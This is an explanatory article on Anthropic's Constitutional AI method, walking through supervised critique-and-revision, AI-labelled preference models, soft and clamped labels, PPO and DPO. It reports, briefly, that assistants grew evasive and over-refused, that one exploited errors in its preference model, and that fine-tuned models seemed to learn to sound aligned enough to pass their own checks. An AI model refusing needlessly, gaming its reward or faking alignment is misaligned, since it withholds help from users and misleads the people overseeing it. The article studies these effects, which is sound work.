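# The Supervised and Reinforcement-Learning Stages of Constitutional AI: What Each Contributes

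## Why Anthropic trained a harmless assistant in two stages

Constitutional AI is a method for training a chat assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label which answers are harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022). People write a short list of principles, the constitution, and a language model applies them. Training has two stages. In the supervised stage, the model learns to imitate answers that a model has criticised and rewritten using the principles. In the reinforcement-learning stage, it learns to produce answers that an AI judge prefers.

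Anthropic began training its Claude models with the method in 2023 and says the approach has since "evolved significantly". The list of principles has grown into a long explanatory document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Claude now uses that document to write training answers and to rank them, which still loosely corresponds to the two stages of 2022.

### From predicting text to answering questions

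A language model is first trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). The result is called a pretrained model. Predicting text is different from answering questions, and a pretrained model given a question may well continue with five more, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) closed the gap in three steps, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained the pretrained model GPT-3 to reproduce them. SFT works token by token, as pretraining does. At each position in the example answer, training slightly raises the probability of the next token.

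Then the contractors ranked several model-written answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a separate network to predict the rankings. This network is a preference model, or reward model. It reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The gap between two answers' numbers gives the probability that a person would choose answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

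Training minimises −log P over the recorded choices, which pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down.

In the last step, the assistant writes fresh answers, the preference model scores each one as a whole, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, making the reward r − λ·KL, where r is the preference model's score, KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Collecting human comparisons, fitting a preference model and training against it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had gone through all three steps to answers from the raw GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

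SFT trains a model on example answers, which show it what to write. RLHF uses comparisons between answers, which also show it what to avoid, and it scores the model on text the model wrote itself.

### The assistant of April 2022

Anthropic wanted an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had proposed this as a working definition of alignment. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, while a harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely refuses to aid dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues already expected helpfulness and harmlessness to conflict whenever a user asks for help with something harmful.

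The conflict appeared in the data a few months later. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold two kinds of conversation with Anthropic's models. In one, workers asked for help and picked the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red teaming) and picked the more harmful answer. The core dataset had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The team trained preference models on the combined data and ran reinforcement learning against them.

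The final assistant succeeded in many ways. Crowdworkers preferred its answers to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though the prompts were fairly easy. It was weakest on sensitive subjects. Many earlier versions had recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. When asked who the most beautiful person is, the final version replied that it had no criteria for deciding and was only an AI assistant. In December, Bai and colleagues reported that the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They attributed this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers.

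The April team also measured the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness directly. A preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and the reverse was also true. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right half the time, so these models had learned a rule that usually picked the wrong response on the other kind of data.

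Training on a mixture mostly fixed this, especially in larger models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest preference model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in their largest (52 billion). But a preference model that can judge both kinds of answer doesn't guarantee a balanced assistant. In an earlier training run, the assistant's harmlessness scores rose to the extreme upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed ordinary. The team concluded that it had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly corrected the imbalance.

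More recent work finds the same tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, at least in small models. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. On one benchmark, the models trained only on harmlessness data ranked the right answer first in about 99% of cases where an assistant should refuse, but in under 6% of cases where it should respond. Of the correct judgments made by at least one single-goal model, the models trained on both goals kept only 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This is a strict measure, because it compares one model with the combined successes of two. On most of the ordinary helpfulness tests, the mixed models scored within a few points of the helpfulness-only ones. Given the April finding about size,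 these percentages probably overstate the problem for a large model.

### Two stages and four models

Reducing evasiveness was one of several motives for the new method. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to read and summarize. Bai and colleagues instead wrote sixteen principles for each stage, which anyone can read. Changing the assistant's aims would mean editing these principles rather than hiring people to label again. The team also wanted to find out how far AI systems could supervise other AI systems, in preparation for models whose work people can no longer easily check.

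The process starts from an assistant trained with RLHF only to be helpful. In the supervised stage, Bai and colleagues gave this assistant red-team prompts, which it tended to answer harmfully, and then instructed it to criticise and revise its answers according to principles drawn at random from the constitution. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the fine-tuned model generated pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a feedback model judged which answer in each pair was better according to one principle at a time. They trained a preference model on these judgments and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning against that preference model to produce the final assistant. This variant of RLHF is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

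Bai and colleagues wrote that the main purpose of the supervised stage was to shift the model's typical answers in advance, so that the reinforcement-learning stage would need less exploration and less training. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior a model already shows occasionally. If asked for advice on shoplifting, a purely helpful assistant will probably write two sets of tips, and choosing between them teaches it little about how to decline well. They reported that the supervised stage already improves the model a good deal, and that the reinforcement-learning stage then "significantly improves performance and reliability".

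Four models from the December work matter for judging that claim.

| Model | Starts from | Training for helpfulness | Training for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful RLHF | Pretrained model | Human comparisons | None |
| HH RLHF | Pretrained model | Human comparisons | Human comparisons |
| SL-CAI | Pretrained model | SFT on answers from the helpful RLHF model | SFT on revised answers |
| RL-CAI | SL-CAI | Human comparisons | AI comparisons guided by principles |

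"HH" stands for helpful and harmless, "SL" for supervised learning and "CAI" for Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues trained the HH RLHF model in the table as a new model for comparison, separate from the April assistant, using harmlessness labels from the earlier period. The April assistant had started from a context-distilled model, which is fine-tuned to behave as if a long prompt (here, fourteen sample conversations) always came before its input. In December the team dropped context distillation because they had seen little benefit from it compared with reinforcement learning.

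People were also more involved than the phrase "AI feedback" might suggest. They made every helpfulness comparison in the table and wrote many of the red-team prompts. The AI replaced human judgment only in deciding which answer was less harmful.

### How to read an Elo score

To compare the models, Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with two at once. Each model wrote one answer per turn, and the worker picked the better. The team turned the resulting win rates into Elo scores, a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If one model's score is d points above another's, its expected share of wins is:

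1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Take a gap of 100 points. The exponent is −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the share is 1/1.56, or 64%. The higher-rated model wins about 64 comparisons in every hundred and loses 36. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, a gap of 400 gives 91%, and equal scores give 50%. The formula also runs backwards: the 57% preference for the April assistant over professional writers corresponds to a gap of roughly 49 points. (The April paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which gives the lower-rated model's share.)

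Preference-model scores measure the same thing as Elo scores, but in different units. One point of the preference-model score r equals 400/ln(10), or about 174, Elo points.

Only differences between Elo scores are meaningful. Bai and colleagues fixed SL-CAI at zero in one set of comparisons, so that score does not measure how harmless SL-CAI is. Helpfulness and harmlessness also have separate scales, so a gain of 100 points on one cannot be treated as offsetting a loss of 100 on the other. The scores also depend on how the judges understood their task. In December the workers had instructions to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless, so a harmlessness score from that work already includes some penalty for evasiveness.

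### What could the reinforcement-learning stage add?

The supervised stage is much easier to run than the reinforcement-learning stage, so it matters in practice what reinforcement learning on AI preferences adds once a model has learned from revised answers. The supervised stage requires ordinary fine-tuning and a model that can follow instructions. The reinforcement-learning stage also requires a large set of AI judgments, a preference model and an efficient reinforcement-learning system for large models. Bai and colleagues noted that the supervised methods might be particularly accessible because they do not need such a system.

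Earlier work at Anthropic suggests that how much comparisons add to imitation may depend on what harmlessness is. Askell and colleagues compared models that learned by imitating good examples with models that learned from comparisons. Learning from comparisons worked much better when answers varied in quality by degree, as summaries do, but made little difference when answers simply passed or failed, as code does when tested. The study measured how well models recognise better answers rather than how well they write them, so it is only weak evidence about training a model to respond harmlessly. If being harmless mostly means spotting a bad request and declining it, imitation might be nearly enough. But if it means declining well, with an explanation and perhaps a useful alternative, then answers vary by degree and comparisons would help more.

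The difference between RL-CAI's and SL-CAI's scores doesn't isolate the effect of AI feedback, because the reinforcement-learning stage also adds human comparisons about helpfulness, many more prompts, and more training. SL-CAI learned from those human comparisons only indirectly, by imitating a model trained on them. Comparing RL-CAI with HH RLHF is closer to a clean test of the labels, since AI harmlessness labels replace human ones, but the two models also have different starting points. None of the four models is an SL-CAI model that received the same amount of extra training in supervised form.

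## The supervised stage: critique, revision and fine-tuning

The helpful RLHF model followed almost any instruction, so in the supervised stage Bai and colleagues had it rewrite its harmful answers as harmless ones for training.

### Writing the revisions

The supervised stage starts with a red-team prompt, a partial conversation that ends with a message meant to provoke a bad answer. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful RLHF model agrees and recommends an invented app. The researchers then append a fixed instruction that tells the model to identify ways in which its last answer was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model writes in its critique that hacking the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. A second fixed instruction tells the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content,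 and the model then advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.

The researchers then discard the first answer, the critique and both instructions. They keep the user's message and the rewritten answer, which look like any other question and reply. A model fine-tuned on such pairs learns to give the rewritten answer straight away, without a principle in its prompt. This method is much like context distillation, except that the model uses the instructions to revise a finished draft.

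A "principle" in this stage is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. Many of the sixteen pairs are near-duplicates that list broad kinds of harm. Others are narrower. One is about whether the answer suits young children, another is about gender bias, and another is about whether the answer sounds like a sensitive friend or therapist. None of the sixteen pairs mentions helpfulness.

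The model sometimes wrote a critique where it should have written a revision. To fix this, the team put five worked examples before each request. Two of the five show that a good answer can be left alone. In both, the critique is favorable and the revision repeats the original answer word for word.

### Four rounds on one question

A revised answer has the same format as the original, so the researchers could repeat the procedure, which they ran four times for every prompt. In one published example from their 52-billion-parameter model, a user wants to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model first suggests going when the store is busy, taking small things like candy and batteries, and avoiding anything with a security tag.

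The model's first critique is that the initial response gives practical advice on committing a crime. It also includes a more strained point, that stealing cheap items can harm lower-income communities. The first revision removes all the tips, describes theft as unethical and illegal, advises against it, and suggests assistance programs or food banks for someone who can't afford groceries.

After the first revision, the answer changes little. In the second critique, the model calls the answer "perfect", then rewrites it anyway, changing a few words. In the third, it writes that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which the answer already did. The new version adds that theft harms others and ends with a plea not to commit a crime. In the fourth, it writes that frank talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, presumably because the randomly drawn principle was the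 one about children. The final answer therefore leaves out the law, a true and relevant point that the third critique had called for.

This is a single example, but Bai and colleagues described the same pattern across the samples they read. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones sometimes helped a little more. They also found that the revisions were rarely evasive. Some of the drift is probably due to chance, because each round applies a randomly drawn principle, so there is no reason to expect four rounds to converge.

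Later work also suggests that the first round of critique and revision brings most of the improvement. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models critique and revise their answers at the time of use, with no training, and found that one round was often enough for constitutions of five to twelve principles. For comparison, they also tested an older method that can revise over several rounds. With twelve deliberately awkward principles in its prompt, GPT-4.1-mini violated them at a rate of 7.7%. One round of the older method cut this to 1.8%. Further rounds cut it only to 1.4% and used almost three times as many tokens.

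Revising an answer that needs no revision may even do harm. When Bell and colleagues switched to a constitution that the model already followed well, one round of the older method raised the violation rate from 0.27% to 0.60%. A difference between rates this small could easily be noise, but the team designed their own method to avoid the risk. The model first scores its draft from 1 to 5 on every principle and revises only if some score falls below 3.

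In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went on to train this as a skill. Their models write a draft, criticise it against 8 to 15 principles at once, and then keep or revise it. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the format, and reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a judge preferred the fine-tuned version in 64% of comparisons with the same model merely prompted to critique and revise. After reinforcement learning, the judge preferred the trained model in 87%. The aim differs from that of 2022 because these models criticise their drafts while answering a user. Anthropic still has Claude critique and revise its own responses during training, according to Fortune (2026).

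### The training data

Bai and colleagues used 182,831 red-team prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a pretrained language model wrote 140,335 after seeing examples. Four revisions per prompt produced 731,324 revised answers. To keep the new model useful, the team added 135,296 ordinary helpfulness prompts, all written by people. The helpful RLHF model wrote two answers to each, which added 270,592 examples.

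If all of this went into training, about 73% of the examples were revisions. If only the final revisions did, the share was about 40%. Bai and colleagues wrote in the overview of their method that they fine-tuned on the final revisions, but in the detailed description they wrote that they used revisions from every step. The detailed description is more likely to be right, because the team also trained a series of models on revisions up to the first, second, third and fourth round. They published no results for that series, which would have shown directly whether the later rounds improve the trained model.

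Fine-tuning started from a pretrained model, so the model had to learn from these examples both how to be an assistant and how to decline requests. Training made one pass through the data, in batches of 1,024 sequences, at half the pretraining learning rate. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model, SL-CAI, less harmful than the helpful RLHF model.

Fine-tuning on revised answers can also work with far less data. In *Reflect*, Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 revised answers. With no principles in the prompt, its average score for following the constitution rose from 1.68 to 4.60 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of that gain may be shallow, because the constitution included conspicuous demands, such as a historical parallel from a non-Western context, which a model can satisfy by learning a template. When the team ran the fine-tuned models through the full critique-and-revision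 procedure, quality could drop. They suspected that the models had learned to sound aligned well enough to pass their own checks.

### Do more revisions, more principles or critiques help?

Bai and colleagues tested three parts of the procedure by scoring the revised answers with preference models. These scores measure the quality of the training data and don't directly measure how a model behaves after training on it.

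The team first tested how the number of revisions affected the answers. They scored the original answers and each round of revisions with three 52-billion-parameter preference models. One was trained on human comparisons of harmlessness, one on human comparisons of helpfulness, and one on both. The harmlessness and combined scores rose with every revision, but the helpfulness score fell.

The fall is less worrying than it sounds because all the test prompts were red-team prompts. A preference model trained only on helpfulness will tend to score useful shoplifting tips above a response that objects to theft and suggests a food bank. The result is therefore little evidence about ordinary requests, for which the training data included unrevised helpful answers.

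The steady rise in harmlessness scores is harder to interpret, because the later revisions hardly look any better to a reader. Bai and colleagues advised taking the scores "with a grain of salt", since preference models become less well calibrated at the high end. The human comparisons behind these models also came from the period when crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, so an answer could gain points by becoming blander. The large first improvement is visible in the text itself, but the evidence for the smaller ones after it depends on the scores.

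The number of principles made no significant difference to harmlessness, which is unsurprising because so many of the sixteen overlap. The team also wanted variety because a range of principles should produce a range of answers, which helps reinforcement learning. They wrote in a figure caption that more principles had improved diversity, but the main text is safer to rely on, and there they wrote that they expected this but had not measured it.

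The last test removed the critique, so the model rewrote its first answer directly. Small models produced less harmless revisions this way. For large models the critique made almost no difference, though scores were always slightly higher with it. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, as in the grocery example. A bad critique does little damage, probably because the revision instruction already tells the model to remove everything dangerous or illegal, and a capable model can do that without an accurate critique.

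Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found something similar. Having a model refine its answer with the help of a critique beat refining it directly only when the researchers generated several critiques and picked the best. Neither kind of refinement did much for small models. Constitutional AI uses the first critique generated, so the small benefit of critiques for its large models is consistent with this finding. The two papers' results for small models are harder to reconcile, and the quality of small models' revisions is a practical problem for replications such as *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), which uses the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

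Bai and colleagues kept the critiques in their main experiments, partly because critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent. Their own samples give reason to doubt this, because a critique that calls an answer perfect does not explain why the model then changes it.

### Why revise before reinforcement learning?

The stated main purpose of the revisions was to reduce the exploration needed in the reinforcement-learning stage, meaning the trial and error before a model happens to write something worth rewarding. The revisions would be useful even if training stopped before that stage.

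How much exploration is needed depends on how often the model already declines. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give a formula that makes this concrete. Let p be the chance that one answer is safe, and let the model write G answers independently. The chance that the set contains both safe and unsafe answers is:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

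The second term is the chance that every answer is safe, and the third is the chance that every answer is unsafe. A direct comparison of safe and unsafe answers requires a set that contains both.

| Chance that one answer is safe | Mixed sets, two answers | Mixed sets, eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 18% | 57% |
| 99% | 2% | 8% |

Constitutional AI compares answers in pairs, one pair for each of the 182,831 red-team prompts. If the model declined 1% of the time on every prompt, only about 3,600 pairs would contain both a harmless answer and a harmful one. If it declined 50% of the time, about 91,000 would. In practice, the rate varies between prompts. Pairs of harmful answers can still be useful, because one answer can be less harmful than the other, but they contain no example of declining.

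A model that already declines 99% of the time, as at the bottom of the table, gives the judge as little contrast between answers as one that almost never declines. An extremely effective supervised stage would therefore leave less for this kind of comparison to teach, unless the harmless answers differ in quality. This is why the team cared about diverse revisions.

Chen and colleagues saw this problem when they trained reasoning models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With a simple safe-or-unsafe reward, half of their eight-answer groups were entirely unsafe. Every answer in such a group gets the same score, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from comparing them. On difficult prompts, the unsafe answers persisted and became more varied.

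Part of their remedy was to show the model safe reference answers during reinforcement learning and train it to imitate them. Across four models, the average error rate, which counts both harmful answers and needless refusals, was between 16% and 25% with GRPO alone and between 2% and 16% with the full remedy. The full remedy also changed the rewards and filtered the sampled answers, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the reference answers. Identical scores should be less of a problem for the 2022 method because its preference model gives graded scores.

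Bai and colleagues started every RL-CAI run from SL-CAI, so they did not test their claim by leaving out the supervised stage. Their RLHF comparison models started directly from pretrained models, and the HH version still became less harmful than SL-CAI, which shows that reinforcement learning can reduce harmfulness without the supervised stage. But those models learned from different preference data, which makes them a poor control. A better control would use the same AI feedback as RL-CAI but start from the helpful RLHF model or a pretrained one.

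Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, ran a test of this kind on a related method. They first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on examples of recognising and refusing harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning with rewards from a judge model. For comparison, they also trained the model without the fine-tuning step, keeping everything else the same.

| Reinforcement-learning step | Reward with fine-tuning first | Reward without it |
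|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.748 | 0.422 |
| 60 | 0.753 | 0.633 |
| 100 | 0.887 | 0.719 |

After 100 steps, the model without fine-tuning had still not reached the reward that the fine-tuned model had at step 20. The exploration argument predicts this result, which is the most direct support for it here. But the experiment used one small model, and the numbers are rewards during training, with no separate safety test of the two versions. The model without fine-tuning was also improving quickly, and 100 steps are too few to tell whether it would eventually have caught up.

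*QA-LIGN* (2025), another safety-training method, begins with supervised training on only 500 examples. The model is still largely unsafe afterwards, but it has learned to draft, reflect and revise, which is meant to make the reinforcement learning that follows easier.

Evidence from outside safety is mixed on whether reinforcement learning needs supervised training first. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning could hardly converge without it, because the base model followed the task so poorly that almost all its answers scored low. But *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a study of medical answers, found that an instruction-tuned model could do without further supervised training, as reinforcement learning alone raised its score from 7.2 to 20.2.

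The medical model scored 25.2 when it was fine-tuned very lightly before the same amount of reinforcement learning. When the fine-tuning used a learning rate a hundred times higher, the advantage disappeared and the model scored 20.3. A supervised stage can therefore help without being necessary, and its effect depends on how strong the fine-tuning is. Bai and colleagues reported only one learning rate for their supervised stage.

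## The reinforcement-learning stage: AI comparisons, a preference model and a reward

In the second stage, SL-CAI writes two answers to each of the same 182,831 red-team prompts, and the feedback model judges which is less harmful.

### Labelling a pair of answers

The feedback model receives a prompt containing the conversation, one principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B), and ending with "The answer is:". In the basic version, Bai and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each option as the next piece of text, rather than having it write out a verdict.

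Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.4 for (A) and −1.6 for (B). The probabilities are then e^(−0.4) = 0.67 and e^(−1.6) = 0.20, and the remaining 0.13 is for text that names neither option. Dividing 0.67 and 0.20 by their sum, 0.87, gives 0.77 for (A) and 0.23 for (B). These normalized probabilities are a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that (A) was more probable.

Each comparison uses one principle drawn at random from sixteen. One reads, in part, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" Another is to choose the answer that sounds more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. The list differs from the supervised stage's in that three principles mention helpfulness, and three are meant to discourage answers that sound preachy, accusatory or condescending. From reading samples, the team judged that varying the principle made the preference model more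 robust than using one principle throughout.

In the basic version, the feedback model was a pretrained language model that had not been trained as an assistant. Its prompt began with a few worked examples showing the format.

### From a label to a score

The preference model has to turn these labels into scores. Call the label for answer A q, and the gap between the two scores d = r_A − r_B. The preference model's own probability that A is better is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), as in RLHF. Training minimises the cross-entropy between label and prediction:

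L = −[q·log p + (1 − q)·log(1 − p)]

With a hard label, q is 1 and this becomes the ordinary RLHF loss, −log p. With a soft label, the slope of the loss with respect to d is p − q, so the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the label. That happens at a gap of:

d = log(q / (1 − q))

For the label of 0.77, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is 1.2, which is also the difference between the two log-probabilities. The loss is 0.54 at that gap, 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.92 at a gap of 3.9, so scoring A far too high gives a higher loss than scoring the answers equally.

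With a hard label, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss, even if the feedback model barely preferred the winner. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, and they suspected this was because the feedback model's probabilities were already fairly accurate.

### Why the team clamped some labels

The team also tried having the feedback model write out its reasoning before choosing, a method called chain of thought. They used the helpful RLHF model for this because it wrote better reasoning than a pretrained model. But the reasoning usually ended by stating which answer was better, so the model then assigned that answer a probability close to 1, even when the case was doubtful.

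Later judge models show the same effect. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how widely a judge spreads its probability over the possible verdicts. When GPT-4o picked the better of two answers, chain of thought cut the average standard deviation of this distribution from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sampling several chains of thought and averaging their probabilities would make the labels less extreme. If four out of five gave A a probability of 0.98 and the fifth gave it 0.02, the average would be 0.79. But this requires several samples for every label. Bai and colleagues instead clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a fixed range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20–80% helped slightly and 40–60% helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results.

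| Label for the preferred answer | Best score gap | Same gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 (soft label from the example) | 1.2 | 210 |
| 0.98 (chain of thought, unclamped) | 3.9 | 680 |
| 0.80 (clamped at 20–80%) | 1.4 | 240 |
| 0.60 (clamped at 40–60%) | 0.4 | 70 |
| 1.00 (hard label) | No limit | No limit |

Without clamping, the trained models gave more extreme responses. The score gaps may explain this. Suppose the feedback model slightly prefers an emphatic refusal with a lecture to a calm one. After chain of thought, the label is 0.98, and the preference model learns to score the lecture up to 3.9 points higher. Reinforcement learning then strongly rewards making every refusal more emphatic. With a clamped label, the lecture gains only about 0.4 points, which other considerations in the same score, such as helpfulness, can more easily outweigh.

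Since almost every chain-of-thought label was near 0 or 1, almost every clamped label must have been 0.4 or 0.6. Clamped labels therefore fail to distinguish clear cases from close ones, just as hard labels do. Because clamping restores no information about how sure the feedback model was, its benefit must come from limiting the gap.

### One preference model for two kinds of feedback

Bai and colleagues trained what they called a hybrid preference model on 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness. People made all the helpfulness comparisons, which were about 43% of the total. The model gives each answer a single score, which has to reflect both qualities.

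The team used no human labels for harmlessness because they wanted to show that the technique worked without them, though they could have mixed human and AI labels for both harmlessness and helpfulness. They left removing human feedback from helpfulness training to future work.

Later results suggest that AI labels can replace human ones more easily for harmlessness than for helpfulness. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained separate preference models on human and AI labels for Anthropic's 2022 conversations, then tested them on held-out human choices. On helpfulness, the human-trained model was right 76.0% of the time and the AI-trained one 67.8%. On harmlessness, the figures were 72.1% and 69.7%. This test favours human-trained models on both qualities, but the gap was more than three times as large for helpfulness.

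### How accurate were the AI labels?

Before using AI feedback for training, Bai and colleagues tested it on 438 questions. Each consists of a conversation and two possible replies, one of which Anthropic's researchers considered better. About half came from an older test on which models already scored well above 90%. The team wrote the other 217, which are harder and mostly about subtle harms. Some of these test whether a model prefers a harmless, helpful reply over an evasive one.

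Preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels answered the same questions for comparison. The language models improved with size, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with the human-trained preference models. Chain of thought helped the larger models significantly, and averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more. The feedback model's probabilities were "reasonably well-calibrated", so options it rated at 80% were right roughly 80% of the time.

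This is good evidence that a large language model can recognise harm, but the test is probably easier than the real task. This is because the researchers wrote their questions to have a better and a worse reply, while two answers that SL-CAI writes to the same prompt will often be similar.

Lee and colleagues measured how often AI and human labels agreed on pairs from real conversations. Their largest judge, PaLM 2 L, matched the human harmlessness label 69.4% of the time with a basic prompt and 72.1% with two worked examples. Some of the disagreement surely comes from flaws in the human labels. In the April project, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and those crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies.

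The order of the answers can also bias the AI's judgments. Lee and colleagues showed their judges each pair of summaries twice, reversing the order the second time. The largest judge picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest did so in 56%. Averaging the two labels corrects for this. Bai and colleagues described no such step in their December paper, though their feedback model was large and random ordering would at least turn the bias into noise. The problem is more serious for a replication that uses a small judge.

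Whether a judge should reason before choosing seems to depend on the judge. Wang and colleagues tested models on the safety questions of RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. When the models chose between two answers, chain of thought raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 72.7% to 78.1% but lowered GPT-4o's from 90.8% to 88.5%. They argue that comparing two answers at once is hard for a small model, so it gains more from reasoning than it loses from giving up gradations of confidence. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also reports that a thinking mode made the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 more robust to every bias tested, including position bias.

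Keeping the probabilities helped even after reasoning. When Wang and colleagues used only Llama's top choice, its 78.1% fell to 71.0%.

In a small test, Lee and colleagues trained two summarisers on different sets of AI labels. The set that matched human choices more often, 78.0% of the time against 76.1%, produced the better summariser. However, that summariser's preference model agreed with people less often, 74.2% of the time against 77.9%, so preference-model accuracy can be a misleading way to choose between sets of labels.

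### Training against the score

With the preference model finished, reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF, starting from SL-CAI. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how much any one update can change the model. The aim is to maximise the average, over prompts x and freshly written answers y, of:

r(x, y) − λ·[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the preference model's score, π(y|x) is the probability the model being trained gives the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability SL-CAI gave it. The average of the bracketed term is the KL term from the description of RLHF. It grows as the model gives more probability to answers that SL-CAI would rarely produce.

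In practice this penalty had very little effect. In April, Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and reported that KL typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually under 0.1 points. They suspected that it might be unnecessary. The December runs used the same settings. Even the small gap of 0.4 from a clamped label is several times larger than 0.1, so the labels did more than the penalty to keep the model from extremes.

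The reinforcement-learning stage also used far more prompts than the preference model was trained on. Bai and colleagues took all the prompts from the supervised stage and added 491,142 red-team and 474,300 helpfulness prompts, all model-generated. Only a quarter of the resulting 1.28 million or so prompts had a comparison attached. The rest could still be used because a preference model can score answers that no person or feedback model has evaluated.

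This ability is also a weakness because the score can be wrong. The April team tested this by splitting their human comparisons in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They then trained assistants against one model and used the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed early in training. Later, the training model's score rose above the check's, which means the assistant was exploiting errors specific to the training model. Larger preference models were less prone to this.

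One way to limit such errors is to train the preference model on the kind of answers it will have to score. This is why SL-CAI, the starting point for reinforcement learning, also wrote the answer pairs. The match is good at first but worsens as the assistant changes. In its April work, the team collected new human comparisons on answers from updated assistants roughly every week and retrained the preference model. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant, even when the total amount of data was the same. In December, Bai and colleagues suggested that AI feedback could automate these updates but left that for later. Some later methods drop the preference model and take the reward directly from a judge model.

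### Direct preference optimization

Most open replications of Constitutional AI replace this whole procedure with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to optimize the same objective. DPO needs no separate preference model and no new answers during training.

The derivation starts from a known result. If training could maximise the objective above perfectly, the final model would give each answer a probability proportional to:

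π₀(y|x)·e^(r(x, y)/β)

The symbol β is the usual name in DPO for the penalty weight λ. Rearranging this formula gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β·log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is very hard to calculate, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the score gap. For a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l, the gap is:

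d = β·log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β·log[π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)]

DPO puts this gap into the ordinary preference-model loss, −log[1 / (1 + e^(−d))], and trains the assistant on it directly, so the assistant is in effect its own preference model. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the gap has the wrong sign.

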